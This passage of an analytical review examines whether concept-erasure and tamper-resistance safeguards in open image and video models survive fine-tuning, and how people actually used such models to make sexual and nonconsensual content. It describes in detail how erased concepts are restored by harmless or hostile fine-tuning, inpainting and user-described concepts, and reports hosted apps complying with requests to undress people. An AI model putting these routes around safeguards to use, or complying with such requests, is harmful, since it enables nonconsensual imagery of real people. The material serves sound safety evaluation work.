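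A classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 14% of the ESD model's pictures before this fine-tuning and in 95% afterwards. The rate rose from 0% to 69% for EraseDiff, another method based on fine-tuning, and from 4% to 39% for MACE, which combines a direct calculation of new weights with LoRA training. When the researchers erased cars, ships and birds instead, EraseDiff's rate rose from 0.2% to 99.5%. Some models even drew an erased object when the prompt asked for a different one, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

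The celebrity result is the strongest evidence in this section that erasure can leave a concept in place. Pictures of other people don't show what a particular actor looks like, so if that actor's face comes back, the weights must still have contained it.

UCE's rates hardly changed, rising from 0.1% to 0.4% for celebrities and from 2.3% to 3.0% for objects. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that its direct calculation, which ties a name to something generic such as "a person", is harder for ordinary training to disturb. In the probes of Lu and colleagues, however, erased concepts were easier to recover from UCE than from any other method. The two results are compatible if UCE cleanly cuts the link between a word and a picture but leaves the model able to produce the picture. Fine-tuning on other subjects wouldn't repair the link, and a searched-for input would bypass it. UCE also did badly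 on the broader category of violence, hate, self-harm and harassment, where a classifier still flagged 65% of its pictures before any fine-tuning, so little had been removed that fine-tuning could bring back.

For a much simplified linear model, Suriyakumar and colleagues derived a lower bound on how far fine-tuning pushes the weights back into the directions that used to carry the concept:

‖P ΔW‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α) √γ / (αλ + 1 − α)

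Here ΔW is the change in the weights, and P keeps only the part of it that lies in the erased directions. α is near 1 when the training picture is almost clean and near 0 when it is almost pure noise. γ is the overlap between the erased directions and the directions in which the new pictures push the weights, and λ is the most the new pictures vary along the erased directions. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.14 if λ = 1 and 0.26 if λ = 0.1. A small overlap can therefore have a large effect where the new pictures barely vary, because they don't constrain the weights there.

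Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the directions of the new training overlap with the erased ones, but the bound as written is weaker. It defines γ by the direction that overlaps least, so if even one direction of the new training misses the erased ones, γ is zero and the bound guarantees no minimum resurgence. The derivation also assumes a linear model, and real generators aren't linear. It is best read as an explanation of how harmless training could restore a concept, and the experiments have to show how often it does.

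*The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful attempt to keep the erased concept out of the new training pictures. After erasing golf balls, the researchers fine-tuned on ten other subjects in turn, from golf clubs to piano keyboards, and used a classifier to discard any training picture that contained a golf ball. The original model drew a recognisable golf ball 98% of the time. ESD-u reduced this to zero, but the rate rose to 34% after four subjects and 54% after ten. With SalUn it rose from zero to 46%. It reached 15% with MACE, 11% with UCE and 4% with Receler.

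Their results for nudity are less reassuring. Receler, which had kept golf balls at 4% and Van Gogh's style at 13%, went from 0% to 61% on a nudity classifier, and MACE went from 16% to 70%. George and colleagues counted a concept as revived only if the pictures also matched their prompts closely. Neither model met that condition, so the classifier may have been reacting to something short of what the prompts described. The test used only 20 prompts. Still, the results suggest that a method can appear stable on harmless stand-ins such as golf balls without being stable on the content the developer wants to keep out.

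Later studies have tested newer models and more deliberate attacks. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) reports restoring erased styles, unsafe content and broader concepts by retraining the weights of both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1, so the problem isn't limited to Stable Diffusion's 2022 design. Whether a concept returns still depends on the concept and the erasure method. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after fine-tuning on 50 images, while Van Gogh's style erased with ESD-x did not.

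Harmless fine-tuning may bring back a removed concept even if nobody is attacking the model. A company that adapts the model to its house style, for example, will have no reason to check whether the concept has returned.

### When the user supplies the concept

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even completely removing a concept would not control what a model can be used for. The argument concerns language models, which can pick up a new idea from an explanation in the prompt.

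"UnUnlearning" uses animals to show how a user can restore a removed concept. A model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly but has to keep "big", "striped" and "cat", because the model needs them for zebras and house cats. A user can then describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask about it. The model answers questions about tigers as well as it did before the removal. A better unlearning method would not help, because the model is already identical to one that never learned about tigers.

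Shumailov and colleagues argue this but report no experiment. O'Brien and colleagues later provided some evidence for it when their filtered language models answered biology questions well with the relevant passage in the prompt.

The tiger argument applies only partly to image models prompted with words alone. Creţu and colleagues found that descriptions alone never got Stable Diffusion to draw Sprigatito. A few sentences leave most details of an unfamiliar appearance unspecified, and an image model of that kind cannot ask or infer what the user meant. Wei and colleagues found, using dogs, that descriptions work better when they combine things the model already draws. The argument therefore applies to CSAM wherever a model retains both parts of the combination.

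Pictures are a much better way to supply a missing appearance. Lu and colleagues cut the centre out of images of erased concepts and had the erased models fill the gap. The task-vector model, which had resisted the searches, completed a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Across all the methods, a classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69% of the completed images, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These figures may overstate the recovery, because the classifier saw the whole image, including the part the researchers had provided. A similarity score for the filled region alone was between 22.7 and 26.9, against 29.5 for the unedited model, so the surroundings helped the erased models but did not fully restore what they had lost.

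How much this matters for prohibited content depends on which parts of it the user can supply. For NCII, an ordinary uploaded photograph supplies the likeness but not the sexual content, so removing sexual content from the model would be a real obstacle. It would be a smaller obstacle if the system accepts several reference pictures, because the user may then supply both.

Image-to-video models are even more exposed than text-to-video models. A text-to-video model generates its own opening frame, which is where Fan and colleagues began their erasure, but an image-to-video model receives that frame from the user. If the frame already contains the concept, the model only has to keep later frames consistent with it, as it does for any other video. It might do this badly for a body it had never learned to draw, though experiments would have to show how badly. But a developer can't remove the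 ability to continue from a given frame, because the product depends on it.

Black Forest Labs trained an editing model to avoid making certain changes to photographs. The model could make those changes without this restraint, which further training may undo, as with any other restraint. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, but only the owner of a closed model can enforce those filters.

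## Can safeguards be built to survive fine-tuning?

Most erasure methods optimise only the model's behaviour at release. ESD, for example, makes the model less likely to generate nude pictures, but its loss does not account for further training. A tamper-resistant safeguard has to survive that training. In most attempts to build one, the developer fine-tunes copies of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that such fine-tuning works badly.

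### An objective with two levels

Write θ for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after someone has fine-tuned them. Let H(θ) measure how good the model is at the forbidden content, and R(θ) how far its response to harmless prompts has moved from the original model's. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, look for weights that minimise

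H(θ) + α R(θ) + β [H(A(θ)) − H(θ)]

The first two terms describe ordinary erasure. The bracketed term is the ability that fine-tuning brings back, and α and β set how much each term counts. A(θ) is the result of an optimisation, since the imagined attacker reduces a training loss, so the problem has two levels. An inner loop runs the attacker's training, and an outer loop changes the weights that training starts from.

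Suppose H runs from 0 to 1, β is 0.5, and R stays the same. A model that starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.7 after fine-tuning scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. A model that starts at 0.2 and rises only to 0.3 scores 0.25, so the outer loop favors it even though it is worse at release.

The method that Li, Gu and colleagues built on this objective is called ResAlign. It measures H by the model's error in predicting the noise in explicit pictures, with the sign reversed, so that a larger error counts as less ability. One round goes as follows:

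1. The software works out which change to the weights would reduce H(θ) and R(θ), as in ordinary erasure.
2. It picks some training pictures and a way of fine-tuning at random.
3. It fine-tunes a copy of the model in that way, for at most 30 steps.
4. It measures how much of the ability has returned in the copy, and calculates which change to the original weights would have reduced it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with other random choices and averages the results.
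6. It discards the copies and moves the original weights slightly in the combined direction.

Step 4 is the difficult one. A change to the starting weights affects every later step of the fine-tuning, and an exact calculation has to keep the whole sequence in memory. Li, Gu and colleagues found that a data-centre processor could manage only three steps. They use an approximation instead. Because fine-tuning rarely moves a diffusion model far, they treat the fine-tuned weights as the point θ′ that minimises

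L(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

where L is the fine-tuning loss and the second term penalises distance from the start. For a single weight on which the loss has curvature h, moving the starting value by 1 then moves the fine-tuned value by 1/(1 + γh). With γ = 1, a weight that the fine-tuning ignores (h = 0) keeps the whole change. A weight with h = 9 keeps a tenth of it, because training pulls that weight to nearly the same place wherever it starts. The outer loop can therefore achieve most by changing weights that later training will leave alone. A cheaper shortcut, which assumes that every change carries over in full, left about 16% of test pictures explicit after fine-tuning, compared with 7% for the full method.

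The objective has a term for harmless prompts but none for harmless training, so a model could in principle score well by becoming hard to train on anything. The researchers checked for this afterwards by personalising the protected model on a particular dog, a cartoon style, several genres of painting and some faces. In most cases, the results resembled the reference pictures about as closely as the original model's did.

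### How much the rehearsal helps

The design had already reached image models, with a defence called IMMA, when Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, added a second aim, which was that an attack should damage the model. Neighbouring concepts such as skin make nudity easier to relearn, so they wanted the model to lose those concepts if anyone trained it on nudity. For a single small fine-tuning step of size τ, their outer loop approximately minimises

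−L_F + τ ‖g_F‖² + τζ (g_F · g_K)

L_F is the model's loss on forbidden pictures, g_F is the gradient of that loss, and g_K is the gradient of the loss on harmless pictures. The first term keeps the model bad at producing forbidden content. The second shrinks the gradient that an attacker would follow, so that relearning starts slowly. The third, weighted by ζ, pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so that a training step that improves the model on forbidden pictures makes it worse at harmless ones.

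Gao and colleagues added this protection to six versions of existing erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the models on a varied set of explicit pictures. After 300 steps, the protected models produced nudity in 13 to 49% of test pictures, depending on the erasure method, and the unprotected ones in 23 to 56%. The protection also delayed the return of nudity only modestly. With a version of ESD that edits the whole denoising network, the unprotected model reached 32% within 50 steps, and the protected one passed that level between 100 and 200 steps. With another erasure method, SDD, the protected model needed fewer than 100 steps to pass the level that the unprotected one reached in 50.

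The self-destruction also wore off. When asked to draw a woman after one step of hostile training, a protected model produced something without human features. The figures improved over the next 11 steps, although their quality stayed fairly low. Training on harmless pictures for 100 steps did not trigger the self-destruction.

ResAlign did much better in Li, Gu and colleagues' tests, but most of those tests examined whether harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident. They fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on one of two harmless sets of pictures, then ran 931 prompts that tend to produce sexual images. A detector flagged 36.0% of the pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage flagged for the protected models.

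| Method | Before fine-tuning | After harmless set 1 | After harmless set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| Meta-Unlearning | not given | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

AdvUnlearn had been the most resistant to relearning Van Gogh's style, possibly because the training in those experiments did not change its text encoder. Li, Gu and colleagues trained the text encoder as well, and on the second set most of the original model's behaviour returned.

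Much of ResAlign's advantage came from varying the rehearsals. Without any rehearsal, the model produced explicit pictures 22.7% of the time after fine-tuning on the first set. Rehearsing with fixed data and a fixed training method reduced this only to 18.3%. Varying the data reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the training method as well reduced it to 1.9%. In a related test, a model trained with rehearsals of only one kind of fine-tuning produced two to three times as many explicit pictures after a different kind.

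ResAlign was less effective against deliberate attacks. In a test of attacks adapted to it, the researchers fine-tuned it on explicit pictures, and the detector then flagged about 24% of its output. By the formula for Q, someone picking from the same prompts at random would need 11 tries for a 95% chance of an explicit picture, compared with 7 on the original model. Li, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that perfect resistance to such training may be impossible, because an attacker can teach the model the forbidden content as a new subject, and diffusion models are good at learning new subjects from a few examples.

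Their theory suggests why accidents and attacks come out so differently. If fine-tuning shifts the d weights by a small random amount of typical size σ, the expected return of the harmful ability is

E[H(A(θ)) − H(θ)] ≈ (σ² / 2d) · Tr(∇²H(θ))

The trace on the right sums the curvature of H along each weight. Penalising the return of the ability therefore pushes the model towards a flat region, where a small shift in the weights changes little. But the derivation assumes that the shift has no preferred direction. That may be roughly true of harmless training, which is unrelated to nudity. An attacker moves the weights in whatever direction restores the content, so the assumption fails in the case that matters most. The researchers suggest that a flat region would also weaken the gradients an attacker follows, but they don't expect to achieve perfect flatness in practice.

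The standard version of ResAlign maximises the error on explicit pictures, so prompts near that subject can produce mosaics, streaks or distorted bodies, sometimes even when the request was innocent. Using ESD's loss instead gives more natural substitutes but weaker protection. With that loss, 6% of pictures were flagged before fine-tuning and 8 to 12% after.

### Defences without an imitated attacker

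*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a two-level method, but its inner loop trains on safe pictures to preserve the model's general quality, and no part of the method imitates an attack. The outer loop raises the error on forbidden pictures and scrambles the model's internal response to them by training each layer's activity to resemble random noise with the same mean and variance. The method scrambles the inner layers because everything in the output passes through them first. Spoiling only the output could leave the concept intact in those layers, where later training would recover it.

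The researchers first tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with harmless concepts. A model that had lost Van Gogh's style through ESD regained it within 100 steps of fine-tuning on 20 pictures, and could apply it to a cat, which none of the pictures showed. The model treated with GIFT produced noise until about step 600, then began to copy its training pictures even when prompted for a cat. Those copies are of little use to an attacker, who already has the pictures.

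Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT against up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit material, the longest attack in any of these studies. They show sample images at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps but give no success rate, so the evidence that GIFT withstands the attack is thin. A handful of failed pictures can't rule out a model that succeeds one time in ten, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of success within 29 tries. GIFT did preserve harmless abilities better than IMMA, which blocked relearning partly by making the model worse at learning anything. GIFT protects against one concept at a time and requires a representative set of forbidden pictures.

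*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from April 2026, describes a step that takes much less computation and that a developer can apply to a model after erasure. The software records the model's internal activity for concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls for a golf ball, and finds the main directions in that activity. It then continues the erasure for 100 steps, removing from each update the part that lies along those directions. If g is the update and P is the projection onto those directions, each step applies g − gP. The procedure takes about six minutes.

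To test it, the researchers fine-tuned erased models on a sequence of harmless subjects in numbered stages. Without hardening, the erased object, golf balls, came back sooner than the erased style, Van Gogh's. After erasure with ESD-u, golf balls returned at stage 1 and the style at stage 6. After ESD-x, golf balls returned at stage 4 and the style never did. The researchers attribute this to a style depending on many parts of the network at once, while an object depends on fewer weights, so less has to change to restore it. That would fit the internal experiments, in which cats and other objects were easier to revive than styles, but one object and one style are a small basis for a general rule.

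Hardening narrowly stopped Van Gogh's style from returning in the ESD-u model. The style's peak recognition rate fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, and the researchers counted anything below 30% as no return. Hardening delayed the return of golf balls from stage 1 to stage 4 in the ESD-u model but did not delay it in the ESD-x model. Hardening with things that look like a golf ball worked better than hardening with other sports balls, which delayed the return only to stage 2.

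The golf ball results contradict the paper's claim that the projection guarantees later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, and nothing in the method supports such a guarantee. The projection limits the developer's own hardening steps, but nobody can make a later user apply it when fine-tuning the model. All the tests also used harmless training data, so they don't show what would happen if someone trained a hardened model on the erased concept.

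### Rehearsing a longer attack

Inner loops are short because long ones take a lot of computation. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, October 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that their length matters a great deal. The experiment concerns a different kind of safeguard, which could help people whose photographs others might upload to an editing model. Existing tools let people add a faint pattern to a photograph before posting it, and the pattern is meant to spoil attempts to edit the picture. The researchers trained part of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to respond to such patterns by turning the picture into high-contrast shapes, while leaving unmarked pictures alone.

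They then fine-tuned the model to ignore the patterns, and measured protection by how much the edits of a marked picture differed from the edits of an unmarked copy. The unmodified model scored 0.225, so they counted protection as gone at or below that level. They compared three versions:

- a version without tamper-resistance training, which started at 0.751 and lost its protection after one epoch (one pass through the attacker's 73 training pictures);
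- a version that had rehearsed attacks of three to five steps, which started at 0.764 and also lost its protection after one epoch;
- a version that had rehearsed longer attacks, which started at 0.743 and still scored 0.622 after 20 epochs.

Kang and colleagues simulate a long attack without backpropagating through all of it. Once per training epoch, they run a longer attack and record the resulting change in the weights. The short inner loop then starts from the weights plus that change, as though the attack were already well under way. Measurements of direction show that the path of a short simulated attack diverges from that of a real attack as the real one continues. This supports the explanation that short simulations fail because they cover only the beginning of an attack.

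This resistance lowers image quality for everyone who uses the model. Reconstruction accuracy on unmarked pictures fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, which means about 3.3 times the average squared error. A second training run was also less resistant, at 0.495 after 20 epochs. The attack changed only one part of the model, and the researchers designed no attack specifically against their defence. They claim only that the defence delays someone with a single consumer graphics card, not that it makes the model secure. It also assumes that the attacker can't get an unprotected copy of the modified part. Anyone can get one for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so only a provider that had never released the unprotected version could rely on this defence.

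### When the real attack differs from the rehearsal

A defence trained against simulated attacks may resist only those attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four defences, three of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found that protection weakened substantially, and sometimes vanished, when the actual fine-tuning differed from what the defender had anticipated. The four included IMMA but not ResAlign, GIFT or Meta-Unlearning, so the result doesn't directly refute those three. Varying the simulated fine-tuning, as ResAlign does, is a sensible response to this weakness, but the variations still come from a list that the developer wrote.

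Language models have a longer record of such defences. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from 2024, is the usual starting point. In each round it simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards, while a second loss preserves its answers to harmless questions. Later evaluations were discouraging. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav cite earlier work in which small adjustments to the fine-tuning defeated defences of this kind. They found that such defences also fail against simple changes to the weights that involve no fine-tuning.

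Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the defences strengthening the model's habit of refusing without removing the harmful knowledge it gained in its original training. In the terms used for image models, these language models are unwilling rather than incapable, and the defences make the unwillingness harder to train away. By contrast, the filtered biology models that withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning had never acquired most of the harmful knowledge.

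In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), Nguyen, Le and colleagues move a language model's weights into "plateau regions", where the loss is so flat that the gradient gives an attacker's training little direction. They report strong resistance to training on purely harmful data under varied conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues, whose negative results appeared the same month, didn't test this defence.

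### What the attack budgets amount to

Hundreds or thousands of steps may sound like a serious attack. When Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered image models, 5,000 LoRA steps took 16 minutes on one graphics processor, or a little over 300 steps a minute. At that rate, the longest tests of the image defences would have taken the following times:

| Test | Steps | Time at that rate | Outcome |
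|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign, explicit pictures | 200 | 40 seconds | about 24% of pictures explicit |
| Meta-Unlearning, explicit pictures | 300 | 1 minute | 13 to 49% of pictures explicit |
| ResAlign, harmless pictures | 500 | 1.6 minutes | explicit pictures stayed rare |
| GIFT, Van Gogh's style | 600 | 2 minutes | noise up to about this point |
| GIFT, explicit pictures | 2,500 | 8 minutes | failed pictures in a few samples |

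These times are rough because a step is one update to the weights, which may use one picture or dozens. The ResAlign test used one picture in each of its 200 steps, so 200 steps with 16 pictures each would process 16 times as many. The size of each update, the number of weights it changes, the size of the model and the speed of the processor also vary. Laboratories even report different training times for the same defence. The projected gradient paper reports about two hours for Meta-Unlearning, while Li, Gu and colleagues report 725 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for ResAlign.

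The conclusion would hold even if the conversion were wrong by a factor of ten, because the longest test would still represent less than an hour and a half on one machine. The developers also chose when to stop testing, so a defence that held for 2,500 steps might have failed at 3,000 or 300,000.

### The ceiling

An attacker can always discard the released weights and train a model from scratch, so no safeguard in the weights can make an attack require more compute than that. For the small models that Creţu and colleagues trained, this limit was about 1,800 times the compute used in the 16-minute fine-tuning. A defence that reached it would have to withstand the equivalent of nine million LoRA steps, 3,600 times the longest test in the table. The practical limit is lower for most potential attackers, because they can download another model without such a safeguard.

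There is also reason to expect an attack to cost far less than the ceiling. The experiment with the cartoon cat Sprigatito suggests that even a perfectly removed concept would be about as easy to teach as any other new subject. To do better, a tamper-resistant model has to be worse at learning the forbidden content than a model that never encountered it. It must also remain good at learning related subjects, including faces, skin, clothing and swimwear, or few people will want to use it. None of the image studies compares its protected model with one that had never learned the concept, so none can separate the effect of removing the concept from the effect of making it harder to relearn.

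A useful experiment would compare three versions of a model: the original, the protected one, and one trained without a harmless concept that stands in for the prohibited content. Researchers could measure how much time and data each needs before it draws the concept at a given success rate. If the protected model took no longer than the one that had never learned the concept, the safeguard would have achieved removal at best. Any additional time would be resistance to fine-tuning. The attackers should know how the defence works, choose their own methods, and continue until they succeed, because the effort needed for a successful attack is a much better measure of the safeguard than the number of steps after which a weak attack was abandoned.

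A defence could still be useful if removing it took much less computation than training a model from scratch. If a defence raised the time needed for fine-tuning from 16 minutes to 16 hours, an attacker would need 60 times the computation, though still only a thirtieth of what training from scratch took in that study. That might put off someone acting on impulse with a borrowed laptop. It would do little against a determined person, who would have to fine-tune the model only once and could then generate as many pictures as they liked. No image defence has yet shown a sixtyfold increase against an attacker free to choose the method.

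The tests also cover older models than the ones people now use: versions of Stable Diffusion from 1.4 to 2.1, its larger successor SDXL, and two community variants. No published study appears to have tested a defence of this kind on a current video model. The computing demands may be part of the reason. ResAlign fine-tunes several copies of the model it protects in every round, and it needed about 56 gigabytes of memory at its peak to protect Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model by present standards.

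## Do imperfect barriers reduce misuse?

A safeguard that takes 16 minutes to undo could still prevent abuse if most potential abusers never try to undo it. Laboratory tests can't settle this, because they measure what an attacker could do, not how many people would do it. The evidence has to come from how people used models released with different safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues collected much of this evidence.

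### Stable Diffusion with and without a filter

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion models, versions 1.x, between August and October 2022. Their training data included pornography. It released the filtered version 2.0 that November and SDXL in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted each model's derivatives on Civitai, which are versions that users fine-tuned and uploaded. They used tags to identify the sexual derivatives, and reported their number and their ratio to the rest. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

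| Model | Sexual derivatives | Other derivatives | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | about 75,700 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | about 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | about 27,600 | 41% |

The filtered model had one two-hundredth as many sexual derivatives as its predecessor. Searches for sexual images on the site returned at least 179,345 hits for 1.x, 128 for 2.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues interpret these results as a strong association between filtering and reduced sexual use.

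But the third column shows that people made few derivatives of any kind from 2.x. 1.x had about 80 times as many non-sexual derivatives, and a filter that affected only sexual use would not have caused that gap. If a third of 2.x's derivatives had been sexual, as with 1.x, it would have had about 370 sexual derivatives instead of 186. Most of the difference in sexual derivatives between the two models therefore comes from 2.x's general unpopularity.

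The filter may also have caused 2.0's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people abandoned 2.0 because it could not generate sexual content. If such content accounts for much of the demand, a model without it may fail to attract the people who make add-ons of every kind. But another user complained that 2.0 was also poor at celebrities and artists, which a nudity filter doesn't obviously explain. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture or the community's preferences may have contributed.

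The loss of add-ons is a less convincing explanation. An add-on made for one model generally doesn't work with another, so anyone who moved to 2.x had to give up a growing collection. But many people moved to SDXL even though that also meant giving up their add-ons.

The recovery with SDXL is limited evidence because nobody outside Stability AI knows how the company filtered the training data, and the technical report doesn't describe it. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to training on sexual content, but they base this partly on the rise in sexual use, so their view is weak evidence that this change caused the rise. SDXL was also a larger model, which could have attracted users for other reasons.

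Even if the filter explained the whole difference, the table would show which model people chose, not how much sexual material they made. Version 1.x remained available for download, so anyone disappointed by 2.x could keep using it. The filter may have only kept these users on an older model for eight months, until SDXL came out.

The barrier they avoided was fairly low. In the tests by Gandikota and colleagues described earlier, version 2.0 still produced about half as many exposed body parts as version 1.4. Users could have fine-tuned it to restore the rest, but few seem to have tried. This supports the idea that a modest obstacle changes behaviour when an easier option is available, but we can't tell from this what people would have done without one.

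### Sexual use as a substitute for abuse

These counts cover sexual content in general, most of which may be lawful. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's popularity for sexual content indicates its popularity for NCII, because searching for NCII itself would raise legal and ethical problems. They note that some of the content is in a cartoon style.

A hand-labelled sample gives some idea of how well the assumption holds. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on Civitai and Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open models. They judged from the names and descriptions that 619 were for sexual content and about 2,080 for depicting an identifiable person, with only 257 in both groups. So more than half of the openly sexual models didn't target anyone in particular, and most models of real people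 didn't advertise a sexual purpose.

Some abuse also doesn't show in the labels. Both sites banned sexual depictions of people without their consent, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. A user can also combine an innocently labelled model of a person with a separate sexual one, and neither label would reveal that use.

The filter's value depends partly on whom it deters. It might mainly deter hobbyists who make pictures of fictional adults, while someone who wants to humiliate a classmate finds another tool. Or it might mainly deter people who want to humiliate someone, if hobbyists are the ones patient enough to fine-tune a model. The Civitai counts would be much the same in either case.

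### Open video models

Kamachee and colleagues used similar methods to study video. They chose ten families of open-weight models that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 10,000 times a month. In November 2025, they searched for the models' names on three sexual and three non-sexual Reddit forums, Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's content.

A few model families dominated. On the sexual forums, 86% of the hits were for Alibaba's Wan 2.x or Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, compared with 40% on the other forums. On Civitai and the archive, Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual derivatives and 41% of the non-sexual ones.

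It is harder to say why. Wan also accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but it made 91% of the other videos too, so on that measure it was the model nearly everyone used. The measures sometimes contradict each other. One family's share of sexual hits on Reddit was a twenty-fifth of its share of other hits, but its share of sexual derivatives on Civitai and the archive was more than twice its share of other derivatives. Some of this may be noise from the search terms, since one of the models is called Cosmos, a word likely to appear on any AI art forum.

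Developers' accounts of their safeguards don't explain which models people used to make sexual content. Alibaba devoted one sentence of its technical report to filtering sexual content out of Wan's training data, and Wan became the most popular choice for this purpose. Another model, whose developer reported no safeguards, accounted for 14% of the non-sexual derivatives but under 1% of the sexual ones.

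Alibaba's filter didn't delay people who wanted to make sexual videos with Wan 2.1 for long, perhaps because it was weak or because users quickly made up for what it removed. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reports that hobbyists adopted the model for this purpose within about 24 hours. The day after the release, a member of a group that shares nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) wrote that someone had already made a sexual LoRA add-on for it.

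Outsiders can't investigate much further, because developers publish so little. None of the ten developers described suppressing sexual content after training, releasing the model in stages, or testing what it could produce after hostile fine-tuning. One reported red teaming for sexual content and CSAM. Five prohibited NCII in their licences. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten, and one replied briefly that it had filtered its data and tested the model, but gave no details.

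Some developers may have done more than they reported, and the researchers read only documents in English. They also point out that developers who publish details invite criticism that competitors who disclose nothing avoid. Black Forest Labs' account of FLUX.2 is much fuller than any of these, but it also lacks a fine-tuning test.

### Fine-tuning once for thousands of users

The earlier formula for an adversary's effort assumes that each adversary adapts the model alone. In practice, most people download somebody else's work. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", nearly all meant to produce photorealistic pictures of a particular person. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Some models depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram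 followers.

Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded these models, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. The average model had about 430 downloads, which shows that a few people did the fine-tuning for a much larger number. Download counts don't measure how many people used a model or what they made with it, and only 14.5% of the models had the tag "sexy".

Any safeguard that relies on fine-tuning being inconvenient is weaker when people can share the results. Suppose 1,000 people would make a sexual image of someone they know if it took one click, and only ten of them are able and willing to fine-tune a model. A filter would stop the other 990. But if one of the ten uploads an add-on that restores nudity, the 990 only need to find and install it. If someone builds a website around the add-on, they can make the image with one click.

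Shared models alone aren't enough for an abuser whose victim is a private person, since nobody will have uploaded a model of her. But editing tools can take her likeness from a photograph, so a shared model may be all the abuser lacked.

### When hosts remove models

If sharing models lowers the barrier to misuse, the sites that host them can raise it again. In May 2025, the hosting site Civitai lost its credit card processor and then banned models that depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment companies and new legislation. Another hosting site soon restricted sexual and celebrity models, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the makers of such models were running out of easy places to post them.

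Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but its users had organised to copy them first. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the copies on Hugging Face. The real number may be higher, because one reporter found these using a list of the deleted models. The uploaders had disguised the copies, so a search for a celebrity's name would not have found them. The deletions therefore made the models harder for casual users to get, but members of the group that had copied them lost very little.

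*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a community on the anonymous forum 4chan, found that members shared almost all their sexual models through a single archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. The sample includes only models that somebody had saved, so it doesn't show what proportion of deleted models disappear for good. The finding still supports the study's advice that hosts should concentrate on preventing publication, because deleting a model doesn't remove copies that people have already made.

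Hugging Face has been slow to delete such models. When the news site Transformer sent it a list in July 2025, the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests.

A year later, the European non-profit AI Forensics examined the company's "Spaces", apps that run in a web browser without installation, in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Its researchers asked nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied with the undisguised request. Of the nearly 500 Spaces they audited, only 3% showed any sign of checking outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded images. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts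 the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what people would ask for. The Spaces collected 1,081 requests in a week and generated no images, according to *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones were to undress or sexualise a person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor, which would be about 50 in that week.

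The proportion of sexual requests is probably much higher on an unguarded editor than on image editors in general, because people whose requests Gemini and ChatGPT refuse have a reason to look for one. But these people used a web page rather than running a model at home, so the page's operator can check their requests even if the underlying model has open weights. Open release leaves the operator to decide whether to do so.

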